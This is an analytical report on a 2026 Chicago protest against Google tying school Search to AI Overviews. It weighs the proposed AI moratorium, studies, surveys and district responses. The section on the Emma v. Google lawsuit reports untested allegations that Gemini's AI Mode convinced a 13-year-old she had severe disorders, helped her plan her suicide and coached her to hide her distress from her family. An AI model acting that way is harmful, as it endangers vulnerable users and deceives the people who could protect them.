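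| Limits on screen time in all grades | CPS and its board | A limit for each grade, and a way to keep track of the hours |
| Public control of classroom technology | School boards and elected officials | A change in how boards choose and supervise products, which no single vote would achieve |

The first two demands depend on each other. AI Overviews are generative AI, so a strict moratorium would cover them, and under Google's rule a school that refuses them loses Google Search. CPS could keep Google Search under the moratorium only if Google changed that rule or a content filter removed the summaries. Some of the organizers' allies might not have minded losing Google. The Action Network invitation quotes Josh Golin of Fairplay, who wanted schools to turn off AI and teach students that Google is "a surveillance and advertising company".

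Cassie Creswell of IFPS told FOX Chicago that a three-year moratorium would also give the board time to hear from everyone affected and write a policy that protects children. CPS had guidance, but parents had just watched it plan and then drop a Gemini rollout, an episode that IFPS board member Jen Jones called "messy" and "confusing".

The demand to limit screen time has the least to do with Google's announcement, since a limit would apply to a child typing an essay in Docs as much as to one asking Gemini for help. A limit would also require CPS to know how long children spend on devices. *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) reports that in early December CPS was still promising talks with its unions on how to give parents this information.

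### Teachers, attention and company power

"We are owed lessons and feedback from the people CPS hired," said Reese Mackey, the Kenwood Academy junior, according to TechSpot. Mackey described those people as passionate about making learning fun, and described the alternative as "a bot whose only job is to be a yes man" that compiles random sources from the internet into a nonsensical answer. The complaint about flattery best fits chatbots, which CPS already blocked on student accounts, but students could still use AI Overviews and AI Mode, which fit the complaint about random sources.

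Kimberly Tobin, who has two young children at Burroughs Elementary, told Focal News that Google's move felt "like an ultimatum" and gave technology companies more influence than she would like over the products "put in front of our kids". She also worried that children who do most of their work on a screen would struggle to focus on anything. But Tobin was not against technology in school. She pointed out that some programs CPS had approved, such as the reading tutor Amira, rely on AI, and said of technology in general that "we want it to be for a purpose".

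Creswell told Eng it was "fundamentally problematic that a for-profit company is dictating the terms" on which technology operates in schools, including how safe or "commercially exploitative" it is. Her objection would apply even if AI Overviews were accurate and good for learning, because Google would still have set the terms.

Mackey's objection would apply even if the school board had chosen the AI, because a student who gets essay comments from a bot would still lose the teacher's. In the published remarks, Mackey didn't mention monopoly, privacy or screen time, which the parents stressed. The parents shared the concern about teachers, and in their invitation they warned against replacing "trained, licensed teachers and counselors" with bots and apps. They argued that students who trust an adult at school are more likely to attend and to speak up when they are afraid. They also complained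 that approved applications were passing student data to AI companies without parents' knowledge, and that data centers pollute the air and water, which a school district can do little about.

One student's remarks are weak evidence of what CPS students want. According to Chalkbeat, another group of high schoolers spent the summer designing a Student Voice AI Council and drafting a "Student AI Playbook" for the district, so at least some students were working on how to use AI rather than keep it out.

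### The moratorium pledge

The three-year moratorium comes from the Pledge to Protect Human-Centered Education, which IFPS asked every school board candidate to sign. The group tracked their answers on a public scorecard, Illinois Families for Public Schools' *CPS Board Candidates* (2026), which also summarizes the pledge. Signers commit the board to four actions:

- Pause generative AI in CPS for three years, Gemini in high schools included, and let the public help shape a policy before any of it resumes.
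- Appoint a chief privacy officer who reports to the district's chief executive and enforces student privacy law.
- Limit screen time in all grades, with a ban on "1:1" devices, meaning one for each child, before third grade.
- Prohibit the collection of biometric data such as face scans, fingerprints and voiceprints, except where a disabled student's plan requires it.

The demands reported from the protest did not include the privacy officer or the ban on biometric data. Illinois Families for Public Schools had argued for both in its *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*. Jones told the board that CPS spread responsibility for student data over too many people and needed "one chief, not too many chefs." Creswell said the district's own database listed no data agreement for about two out of three products, although Illinois had required districts to post such agreements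 for more than five years.

Creswell also told the board that the privacy officer was the only part of the pledge that would need a new budget line. That may be true, but the other parts could still cost money. If CPS stopped using Amira, for example, someone would have to work with the struggling readers instead, and the district was already short of funds.

### What the moratorium would and would not stop

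The moratorium would clearly stop the Gemini chatbot in high schools, including the school-by-school rollouts that CPS had left open.

The pledge would apparently also cover teachers. Chalkbeat describes it as a ban on AI use by "CPS students and educators", and the scorecard's summary makes no exception for staff. Taken literally, the pledge would keep a teacher from drafting a lesson plan with Gemini. It would also keep a school clerk from using it for paperwork, which CPS was training employees to do in August, although most of the protesters' reasons don't apply to clerks.

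Amira is harder to classify. The moratorium covers generative AI, and CPS calls Amira an "AI-supported" reading tutor, which leaves unclear whether it is generative. The ban on biometric data is more likely to rule it out. Creswell told the board that the Federal Trade Commission treats voice recordings as biometric information, and Chalkbeat gives recordings by literacy software as an example of what the pledge would prohibit. But the scorecard uses the word "voiceprints", which usually means patterns that identify a speaker, and a program can record a child reading without making one. IFPS clearly wants the ban to cover Amira, but a board that adopted the scorecard's wording could end up arguing over whether it does.

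The exception for disabled students refers to an IEP or a 504 plan, legal documents that set out the support a school must give a particular student. In the summary, the exception applies only to the ban on biometric data. The pledge's moratorium would not exempt a student whose plan calls for a generative AI tool, perhaps to simplify a hard text. Federal law would still require CPS to follow the student's plan, so the board would do better to write the exception into both rules.

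The pledge would ban only individual devices before third grade, so a second-grade teacher could still show the whole class a video. Chalkbeat overstated the ban when it wrote that the pledge would eliminate school screen time in those grades.

If the new board adopted the moratorium in early 2027, it would last until early 2030. The seventh grader with the question about the Chicago River would be in tenth grade by then, and Mackey would have graduated.

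### Eleven signatures on a board of 21

Eng counted at least 11 pledge signers among the people who won board seats in November. Eleven is the smallest possible majority of the 21-member board. If there were only 11 signers and no other member supported a moratorium, one signer changing their vote would defeat it.

However, a member's signature does not guarantee a vote for a moratorium. IFPS had told the old board on August 27 that it didn't need to wait for the election, and by early September, 13 of its 21 members had signed too, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' (IFPS) *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools* (2026). This was a larger known majority than the new board had, but three months later the old board had not adopted a moratorium. Some members may have preferred to leave the decision to their successors, or may have signed with reservations. Debby Pope, a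 retired educator on the old board, signed but told Chalkbeat she worried that an outright ban might make it harder to teach children how AI works.

The scorecard also understates the opposition. It lists 24 candidates as having signed, one as having refused and 21 as silent, but two of those 21, Victor Henderson and Ellen Rosenfeld, had told reporters why they would not sign or had not signed.

Karen Zaccor, who signed on August 3, told Eng that the resolution she was preparing with the parents' groups would deal with generative AI, screen time and privacy. The pledge covers the same subjects, but it is not clear whether the resolution will include the full three years or cover teachers. It could start a process rather than impose an immediate ban. Jones told the board that Los Angeles had approved its screen-time policy two months after a board resolution called for one.

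Which board hears it will depend on when Zaccor introduces it, since the fully elected board takes over in January. Kelleher reported that Zaccor asked CPS for an update at a committee meeting on December 3 and heard about its plans for filtering Google Search, but still heard nothing about a moratorium.

### The rules in New York, Los Angeles and Frederick County

Chicago's parents could point to three districts that had already restricted AI. New York City and Los Angeles announced moratoriums on September 2, 2026, according to Oliveira's *New York and Los Angeles Ban Student-Facing AI (For Now)*. In October, the school board in Frederick County, Maryland, voted 6–1 to restrict students' use of AI. Only weeks earlier, the district had let older students try Gemini with a teacher's permission. TechSpot reported that board members objected because parents had not been warned and teachers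 could not turn the tool off on students' devices.

| District | Grades | Length | Who or what it covers | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Preschool to 8th | One year (2026–27) | Generative AI that students use | Some products already common in the lower grades; high schools may use approved tools in supervised pilots and career programs |
| Los Angeles | All | One year (2026–27) | Generative AI on student devices | None reported |
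| Frederick County | Pre-K to 12th | No end date reported | Students' use of AI | Lessons about AI; accommodations for disabilities |
| Chicago, as the pledge proposes | All | Three years | Generative AI, for students and educators | For disabled students, but only from the ban on biometric data |

The Chicago proposal would last three times as long as the New York and Los Angeles moratoriums, and it is the only one of the four that would clearly cover teachers' own use of AI. The Los Angeles moratorium is the closest to it in grades covered. New York is closer on individual devices, which it bans before third grade, as the pledge would. Los Angeles allows them from second grade.

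In New York, a coalition with a similar demand campaigned for two years and won a ban that doesn't cover high schools. IFPS reported that the coalition was happy the city had begun to act but apprehensive about the "many carve-outs". Zaccor and her allies could also have to accept exceptions if they need votes from members who didn't sign the pledge.

### The case against a moratorium

Janice Jackson, a former chief executive of CPS who now leads an education program at the Aspen Institute, a think tank, told Chalkbeat that "an outright ban is unproductive". She thought adults had a responsibility to find ways for children to use the technology without "irreparable harm". She argued that students who never learn to use AI well at school would be at a disadvantage compared with those in better-resourced districts. But she called a lot of what companies sell to schools "junk" and shared the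 parents' worry about student data.

Her argument about disadvantage is much stronger for teenagers than for small children. A high school junior may need to use AI at college or work within two years, while a kindergartner has more than a decade of school left. The pledge would treat them alike, whereas New York's rule lets older students use approved tools under supervision. Creswell answered that children can have "a low-tech education and learn everything you need to know", which is more plausible for reading and arithmetic than for preparing for a job that involves AI.

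Jackson also said teachers were using AI to plan lessons more efficiently for students with different needs. This is a good reason to leave teachers out of the moratorium. A teacher who saves an hour on planning could spend it giving students the personal feedback that Mackey asked for.

Henderson, who ran for board president and lost, told Axios that schools should protect children "while preparing them for the world they are entering." Pope had a similar concern about teaching students how AI works. Frederick County's exception for lessons about AI largely addresses that concern, and Chicago could copy the exception and still keep the pause.

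Rosenfeld, who ran unopposed, agreed with many of the concerns in the pledge, but she was uncomfortable with a sweeping commitment that would last for years and unsure how much power the board had to impose it. The state has not told districts what to do. The Illinois State Board of Education's *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026) presents the state's guidance as support for "informed local decision-making". But the guidance covers how to integrate AI thoughtfully, with educators in the central role, and does not recommend a moratorium.

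Other critics worry more about losing Amira than about losing chatbots. In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap argued that blanket bans could deprive children of early help with reading. He cited New Mexico, which has been under a court order since 2018 to improve education for its most underserved students and turned to Amira in 2025. Casap also compared the backlash against classroom AI to families' refusal of the measles vaccine. The comparison goes too far, because classroom AI doesn't have the decades of settled science that support the vaccine. But the concern about reading is reasonable, since a struggling reader can't easily make up three lost years. The Chicago board could address it by adopting the pause on generative AI but exempting reading tutors, with strict rules on what happens to the recordings.

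## The evidence behind the demands

The organizers supported their case with a product test, a survey, a think tank's report, an accuracy figure, a lawsuit and several claims about student data and test scores. Some of this evidence is strong, but some of it supports a narrower point than the organizers made.

### The homework test

The claim that Google's AI completes children's homework "every time" comes from *Google Search* (2026), a test of AI Overviews and AI Mode by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Researchers set up Google accounts for two fictional children, aged 11 and 15, and ran more than 2,600 interactions between May 19 and July 1, 2026. They gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half of them math problem sets and half humanities essays. For every assignment, it returned a complete answer that a student could hand in.

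The 180 requests are a total for both accounts, so the number of different assignments may have been smaller. The result is still convincing, because if AI Mode refused just 2% of such requests, it would answer 180 in a row without a refusal only about one time in 40.

The test shows what AI Mode will do when a student asks, but not what students actually ask it to do. Common Sense Media did not report how many of the answers were correct or measure what children who rely on them learn. Its argument about learning comes from neuroscience, which treats the effort of working through a problem as a main way children develop reasoning and memory.

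The homework result also applies only to AI Mode. Students have to open it, but attaching a photo or file to a search does this automatically. Our seventh grader could photograph the worksheet on the Chicago River and get it back filled in.

The tests used family accounts, not school accounts. The difference probably matters little for Chicago, because Google had confirmed that the AI in search works the same way for all users, and CPS had not found a way to filter out AI Overviews.

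### Why the rating was "unacceptable"

Google's "unacceptable risk" rating depended mostly on how its AI responded to children in danger. The Chicago invitation quotes an article that mentions the homework result first and the rating last, so a parent could easily conclude that Google got the rating because its AI does homework.

Common Sense Media rates products on eight principles, using a five-step scale from minimal to unacceptable risk. A severe harm that happens often enough makes the whole product unacceptable, however well it does on the other principles. To test for such harm, the group wrote 214 prompts for each feature in which a child clearly needed a hotline or medical help, and required suitable help in 95% of the responses. AI Overviews offered it in 58%, missing about 90 prompts, and AI Mode in 77%, missing about 49. These results were enough to fail Google's search AI, regardless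 of how it handled homework.

| What the researchers tested | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the homework assignment | Not reported | 100% |
| Offered a hotline or medical referral when a child clearly needed one | 58% | 77% |
| Answered questions with a known answer correctly | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| Rejected a question based on a false premise | About 50% | About 80% |

AI Mode did better than AI Overviews wherever the group compared them in these tests, but the homework complaint is about AI Mode. A school concerned mainly about cheating would want to remove AI Mode first, while one more concerned about safety and accuracy might start with AI Overviews.

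Google said it could not replicate many of the results, and the group's own findings may explain why. When researchers repeated history questions word for word, 43% of the questions produced answers that differed in accuracy, depth or perspective. Google and the researchers could therefore ask the same question and truthfully report different results. Google also said it had fixed some of the problems before publication, but the group had not checked that claim.

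The rating also depended on the fact that schools could not turn off the AI in search. The group had rated the school version of the Gemini chatbot "High Risk", one step better, partly because schools can turn it off. Its first recommendation was that Google turn off the AI in search by default on school accounts and let schools decide whether to enable it, which is close to what the protesters wanted.

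### How many children use AI for homework

Eng wrote that 2026 data showed students "increasingly" using AI and its overviews to do their homework. The source is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. It was the first in a planned series, so it cannot show an increase by itself. The polling firm SSRS invited the children through parents on its survey panel, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). Some children may therefore have hesitated to admit to cheating.

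Three-quarters of the children had used AI summaries in search results, more than had used chatbots. Of those who had used any AI, 85% had used it for help with schoolwork, or about 73% of all the children surveyed. But that help could have been anything from checking a sum to copying an essay.

A second survey, Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), separates these uses. Researchers at the University of Chicago's NORC interviewed 1,017 teenagers for it in April and May. Seven in ten used AI for schoolwork, and a quarter of those, or about one in six of all the teenagers, sometimes used an answer unchanged. Larger shares of the AI users asked it for ideas (45%) or used it to check finished work (43%). When they got stuck, 12% of all the teenagers said they usually began with a search that offered an AI summary, while 26% began by asking a teacher or parent.

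The protesters were right that this is common, but most teenagers do not report routinely handing in AI-generated work. The survey also gives the Chicago board a practical reason for caution about a moratorium, which would keep AI off school Chromebooks but would not stop students from using it for homework. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had found a tool blocked at school, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device.

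### The Brookings report

Supporters of the moratorium pledge cite *A new direction for students in an AI world*, a report by the Washington think tank Brookings. The report concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits". Brookings published it on January 14, 2026, according to Mishra (2026), who contributed to the report and gives the date in *An AI Premortem*.

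A premortem is an attempt to work out how a project could fail before it does. Over a year, the Brookings team consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists in 50 countries and reviewed more than 400 studies. It also used a Delphi panel, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

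Asking people to imagine failures is a good way to collect things that might go wrong, but a poor way to measure how often they do, because people who look for failures will find plenty. Brookings also looked at AI's benefits and concluded that the harms "overshadow" them. It argued that overreliance on AI damages children's basic capacity to learn, and that a child who has lost some of that capacity may not be able to enjoy the benefits. The argument is reasonable, but it is a judgment about priorities rather than a calculation of harms and benefits.

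William Penuel, an education professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, made a related criticism in his review for the National Education Policy Center, *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026). Penuel found the Brookings report useful for its breadth, but objected that it did not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type. A careful experiment could count about as much as an interview with someone who was worried, and readers could reach quite different conclusions.

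The report also gives the pledge less support than the quotation suggests. None of Brookings's 12 recommendations is a moratorium. One is to use AI tools that "teach, not tell", and another is to prepare teachers to teach with AI. If the Chicago board adopted the pledge as written, it would have to delay both for three years. The finding gives the board a stronger reason to choose AI tools carefully than to allow none.

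### Twenty searches

Eng's article also mentioned that AI Overviews are inaccurate about 10% of the time. The figure comes from an April 2026 New York Times report, which other papers reprinted, including the Miami Herald (*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*). At the Times' request, an AI startup called Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions that OpenAI built. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The answers were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, so the more recent error rate was 9%.

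Suppose a student makes 20 searches for a project, each with an AI Overview. At a 9% error rate, an average of 1.8 answers would be wrong (20 × 0.09). If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are right is 0.91²⁰, or about 15%, so the student would have about an 85% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

Oumi also checked whether the linked web pages fully supported the answers that were correct. In October they fell short for 37% of the correct answers, and in February for 56%. Applied to the same 20 searches, its results look like this:

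| Average out of 20 searches | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Right, but the links do not fully support the answer | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| Right, and the links support the answer | 10.7 | 8.0 |

A student using the summaries in February would have got more right answers than one using them in October, but could have confirmed fewer by opening the links. For schools, that decline may be the more worrying trend. Teachers tell students to check their sources, but a student who did so in February would often have found that the source did not fully support the summary, even when the summary was true.

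The rate for real homework could be higher or lower. Google said the test had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Its questions tend to be about details, such as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, while the reason Chicago reversed its river is much better known. Oumi also graded the answers with AI, which can make mistakes too. But Common Sense Media got a similar figure for AI Overviews with its own questions a few months later. It found that both features were fully accurate only about 75% of the time on stories from the previous few days, which matters for a current-events assignment.

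Oumi also did not test whether users would have got better answers from ordinary search results, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* pointed out. A student with a plain list of links might pick a bad website or misread a good one. The 9% error rate is a reason to teach students to distrust the summary, but it does not show that they would make fewer mistakes without it.

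### *Emma v. Google*

The most serious claim at the protest came from a lawsuit by the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called Emma in the complaint. They sued Google in a California court over conversations she had with AI Mode on her school Chromebook. No court has tested their account, which follows.

According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, Emma was a straight-A student with no history of mental illness. AI Mode appeared in response to an ordinary search, and she began using it heavily in December 2025. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month. The complaint alleges that Gemini persuaded her that she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. On March 17 the school's monitoring software flagged a document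 titled "Funeral". Her parents learned of the danger that evening, and her father intervened in time.

Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google Search, according to *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The New Indian Express. This part of the case bears most directly on Chicago, because CPS was in much the same position in November. Generative AI tools were blocked on student accounts, but the AI in search was still available.

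#### When the family sued

The organizers gave different dates for the lawsuit. The Chicago and New York invitations on Action Network give Thursday, which would be November 5. Four Norms and the family's lawyers give November 4, the day after Google's announcement. But AFP and the New York Times reported that the parents had filed on Monday, November 2; the Times passage appears in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) also gives November 2, along with a case number, and says the lawyers announced the suit on November 4.

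Monday is therefore the most likely date. The lawyers probably used the date of their announcement. The organizers who wrote "Thursday" may have relied on news coverage, since AFP interviewed one of the lawyers that day. The family sued the day before Google announced its search restriction, so the suit was not a response to it.

#### A chatbot as a defective product

The parents bring several claims, including negligence and a claim under California's new law on companion chatbots. In their central claims, they argue that AI Mode is a defective product. They allege defective design, meaning that the company could have built the product more safely, and failure to warn, meaning that it did not tell users about a danger it should have disclosed.

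Lawyers have already used this approach against social media companies. *Meta Verdict Sharpens EdTech Litigation Against Google's Chromebooks* (Nhando, 2026) describes two juries that accepted the argument that the companies' design choices, not users' posts, caused the harm. Emma's case is simpler in one respect, because Google's own model wrote the messages.

Google is likely to argue that messages are not products, as it did in another Gemini case, over the suicide of a man in Florida. According to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), the company argued that people cannot sue over a "hazard" found in the words and ideas they exchange with a general-purpose AI model, and that the First Amendment protects more than speakers. If a California court agreed, the parents would need to rely on what they allege about features other than the words: that AI Mode appeared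 without anyone asking for it, that Google never alerted an adult, and that Google withholds from schools and parents the chat records that it gives to ordinary account holders.

Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously". Google also argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. Common Sense Media found some support for this, since AI Mode offered a hotline or medical referral in 96% of its tests involving suicidal thoughts. But it also found that AI Mode lets a user continue the conversation after a crisis message, while Google's Gemini chatbot sometimes makes the user stop. The family's lawyer, Andrew Liddell, described the same weakness to AFP, saying Emma could "keep going back over and over and over again". Tests of a model's first response can miss failures that affect a child who talks to it for months.

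Cause and effect will be hard to prove. Emma's distress and her heavy use of AI Mode began in the same month, and either could have led to the other. In the survey of children aged 9 to 17, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never, but Common Sense Media acknowledged that the link could run in either direction. Google may also blame the school, whose monitoring software, by the lawyers' own account, was misconfigured and sent the alert to a counselor who had left nine months earlier.

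Liddell told AFP that schools should turn Search off until Google either removes AI Mode or makes it safe for every student. The protesters wanted schools to keep Search without the AI, but if Google refused to make either change, following Liddell's advice would leave a school without Google Search, the outcome they were protesting against. Others have since sued over the same products, including parents from eight states who want Gemini removed entirely from Google's education products, as Education Week reported in *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026).

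### Student data and the PowerSchool settlement

The Chicago invitation claims that "dozens" of applications approved by CPS share student data with AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that parents have had "no knowledge or say". It names none of the applications and gives no source.

The claim is plausible in a narrow sense, because most companies that sell AI features to schools do not build their own large models. A writing tool that runs on an OpenAI model has to send a student's paragraph to that model to comment on it, which is a form of sharing. The AI company may also keep the paragraph or train on it, which the companies on the CPS list of approved AI products have promised not to do. The organizers' wording covers both sending the paragraph and keeping or training on it, and a parent would reasonably worry more about the keeping and training.

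CPS could settle much of this by publishing, for each approved product, which AI companies receive student data and what they may do with it. Creswell's complaint in August that about two-thirds of products had no data agreement in the district's database suggests that CPS was not close to doing so. "No say" goes too far, since parents can opt out of particular AI tools, but they can only do so if they know that a tool contains AI.

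In another lawsuit, parents accused Google of unlawfully collecting student data through Chromebooks and its Workspace software. Google replied that it had the schools' consent and did not need the parents', according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). This lends some support to the organizers' complaint about having no say, whether or not the claim about the dozens of applications is true.

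The invitation also lists, as background, a February 2026 Government Technology headline, "PowerSchool, Chicago Schools Agree to Pay $17.25M Settlement." PowerSchool sells schools software for managing student information. The headline names the district as one of the parties paying, so parents can fairly raise it when CPS asks them to trust its handling of data. But the headline does not mention AI, and defendants often settle without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement is not evidence that any CPS application shares data with OpenAI or Anthropic.

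### Is there "no evidence" that the technology helps?

The invitation says there is "no evidence" that the spread of Chromebooks, Google Classroom and Google's generative AI has improved academic results. Four Norms makes the same claim and adds that test scores are falling. The "no evidence" claim is much stronger for Chromebooks than for generative AI.

Good evidence on whether Chromebooks work would be hard to find now. Researchers would need to compare schools that have them with similar schools that don't, and Nhando reports that 93% of American school districts planned to buy Chromebooks in 2025. This comparison was easier when only some schools gave each child a laptop, but the organizers do not discuss any studies from that period. Falling test scores are not enough to show whether Chromebooks work, because the pandemic and many other changes affected schools in the same years.

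Google Classroom is even harder to judge. Teachers use it mainly to hand out and collect assignments, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to raise test scores. A district might reasonably buy it to save teachers' time.

There is some evidence that generative AI can help students learn, so the claim of "no evidence" is wrong. Google's trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.258 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, which is respectable for eight weeks.

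The comparison with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress sounds more impressive than it should, because the researchers assumed a small yearly gain. Dividing 0.258 by those numbers puts it at only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. Where children normally learn more in a year, the same gain would equal fewer months of typical progress. Google was also testing its own product, in schools very different from Chicago's. In Chicago, the product would replace different lessons and a different kind of help.

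Bastani and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in an independent experiment with high school students who practiced with AI. Common Sense Media summarizes the study as showing that general-purpose AI can harm learning, while AI designed to tutor led to "both higher grades and more retention". The claim about tutoring is probably too generous. The tutoring version helped students a great deal during practice and avoided the harm done by the ordinary chatbot, but on a later exam without AI, its users did about as well as students who had never had it.

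The two experiments are compatible, since they tested different tutors on different students for different lengths of time. Both suggest that the design of the AI matters a good deal. The Bastani result also supports the parents' main complaint, since the version that did harm readily gave answers, as AI Mode does. Two-thirds of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork told Common Sense Media that it helped them understand the material, and 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments.

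### Guided Learning

Google's reply to the complaint about quick answers is Guided Learning, in which Gemini asks questions instead of giving the answer. Students have to remember or work out something at each step, so they do at least part of the thinking.

The idea fits the evidence fairly well. It resembles the tutoring version in the Bastani experiment, and it is what Brookings meant by tools that teach instead of tell. Common Sense Media also recommended that Google recognize homework questions searched from student accounts and redirect students to learning support.

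The weakness of Guided Learning is that students can leave it. Common Sense Media tested the school version of the Gemini app in January 2026 and found Guided Learning "easy to switch out of", according to its *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*. The app would also write full essays or complete homework when a student asked. The students most likely to switch are those who only want to finish their work, and the parents were most worried about them.

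The version for Search could be stricter, because an administrator chooses it for the whole school. If students can't change the setting, Guided Learning would remove the easiest way for them to get a finished worksheet on a school account, though they could still use a phone. Google had not published results for Guided Learning in Search by the time of the protest. Its planned pilot would be most useful if it compared Guided Learning with a plain list of links and tested the students afterward with the AI turned off.

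## What the school district and Google did in response

Chicago Public Schools was already restricting AI when the November 11 protest took place. Three weeks later, the district had a plan to remove AI Overviews from students' search results. Google kept its rule, although its employees, a group of parents and several members of Congress were by then also objecting to it.

### The block on chatbots

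CPS was blocking generative AI tools on student accounts by November 10, the day before the protest, according to CBS News. Seminera wrote that the district had "recently" blocked tools including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Neither report gives the date the block began. Seminera's sentence links to the CBS article, so "recently" may mean only that CBS had just reported the block.

Most students probably lost little. Education Week reported in September that Anthropic bars minors from Claude and offers its classroom product only to teachers. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students, and teenagers use ChatGPT through personal accounts, so CPS had no ChatGPT service to withdraw. Of the three chatbots, only Gemini was open to students of all ages through their schools, and CPS had already dropped its plan to offer it to high schoolers.

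The block may have extended an existing restriction to students' homes. Chicago Public Schools (CPS) already kept unapproved AI products off its network, but a student who takes a Chromebook home uses the family's internet connection. A block tied to the student's account can work wherever the student signs in. Some older students may also have lost access to Perplexity, an AI search engine that CPS's list of AI products allowed students aged 13 to 17 to use with a parent's consent. It is unclear whether the block covers Perplexity.

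CPS therefore seems to have tightened an existing restriction rather than introduced a new one. It did so before the protest, so the protest itself can't have been the cause.

The block also left the AI Overviews in place. On November 9, CPS officials told Eng that they had not yet decided how to respond to Google's policy.

### The statement on the day of the protest

Two days later, a CPS spokesperson told Seminera that the district was "actively exploring all options to independently suppress" the AI Overview. It would have to do so without Google's help, since Google offered no setting for it. CPS would look for another search engine only if that failed, although TechSpot reported in its headline that Chicago would rather lose Search. The district gave no deadline and named no replacement.

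The district was still considering the second option a week later. Rubin's *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI* cites a November 18 New York Times report that Chicago, New York and Los Angeles were all considering other search engines.

Switching search engines would be much less work than leaving Google, because the schools could keep their Chromebooks, Docs and Classroom. An administrator can change the default search engine from the same control panel used to manage the laptops. Choosing a replacement would be harder, because other search engines also produce AI summaries, and CPS would need one that lets a school turn them off and that meets Illinois's rules on student data.

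### How a filter can remove an AI Overview

The browser receives a page of search results as code and draws the page from it. The code is divided into blocks, one for the AI Overview and one for each link.

Suppose our seventh grader asks Google why Chicago reversed its river. Google returns a page with a summary about sewage and drinking water at the top and the links to the museum and the encyclopedia below. A content filter on the student's account can run a small program in the browser whenever a results page like this opens. The program finds the summary's block, perhaps by its heading or a label in the code, and stops the browser from displaying it. The links are in other blocks, so they move up the page.

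Months before Google announced its restriction, Fairfax County, Virginia, the country's ninth-largest school district, built a browser plug-in that hides the summaries, Rubin reported. Niles Community Schools in Michigan made a similar tool and posted it publicly early in 2026 so other districts could try it for free. Companies that sell web filters to schools have also added the feature.

A filter could also add "-ai" to every search before it leaves the browser, so students wouldn't have to remember to type it. AI Mode is easier to block because it opens on its own page, which a filter can treat much as it would a website.

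All of these methods depend on things that Google controls. If Google renames the label that a filter searches for, the summary will reappear. If it puts the summary in the same block as some of the links, the filter may hide those links too. It could also change what "-ai" does. Google redesigns its results page for its own reasons and doesn't have to warn anyone, so any of this could happen without Google meaning to act against schools. A district's staff might learn about the failure from a teacher who notices that the summaries are back. CPS would benefit from running a few searches every morning on a test student account.

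A filter also doesn't exempt a district from Google's rule. Once the restriction takes effect, CPS will have to turn on Search with its AI and then hide the part it doesn't want. This would give students roughly what the protesters asked for, but only while the filter worked and Google allowed it. Fairfax had used its plug-in for months without any reported objection from Google.

### How Los Angeles did it

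Los Angeles turned off AI Mode on students' school devices at the start of the school year but left AI Overviews on. On Friday, November 13, several members of Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. By Monday the AI Overviews were gone, according to the Associated Press report *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026).

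The district did not announce that it had blocked AI Overviews. Parents sent the group videos of their children's laptop screens showing that the summaries had disappeared, and the district confirmed the change when activists asked. It later said it had "temporarily suspended" AI Overviews to keep students' experience safe and age-appropriate. Merod dated the block to September, possibly because Los Angeles announced a wider ban on student AI that month, but the parents' videos and the district's confirmation make mid-November more likely.

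The district has not explained its method. It said in its statement that it regularly evaluates "third-party tools", and Ortutay and colleagues thought it had probably used one. The obvious candidate is Lightspeed, the web-filtering software that Los Angeles uses to enforce its AI ban, according to The LA Local. The software also works on personal devices, but only if the student signs in with a district profile. A child in Los Angeles can therefore still get an AI Overview on a phone by using a personal account.

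Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, drew applause at a meeting of the board's AI committee when he said that Los Angeles was not bound to Google's products if they didn't fit its priorities. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," he said.

San Francisco's school district had blocked the summaries and Google's AI chatbot on student Chromebooks by December 5, after more than 1,200 parents signed a petition, according to Focal News' *SFUSD Blocks Google AI Search Features on Student Chromebooks* (2026).

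### Google's reply and its employees' petition

Google did not address the Chicago protest when Eng asked about it beforehand. TechSpot reported afterward that a company spokesperson said Google was working to improve Search for classrooms and was testing Guided Learning. This addressed the complaint that AI gives children finished homework, but did not explain why a school couldn't have Search without AI.

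Google gave much the same answer two weeks later. It told Ortutay and colleagues that it shared parents' worry about students using AI to "shortcut learning" and was "listening closely" to educators, but it still said AI Overviews were an integral part of Search.

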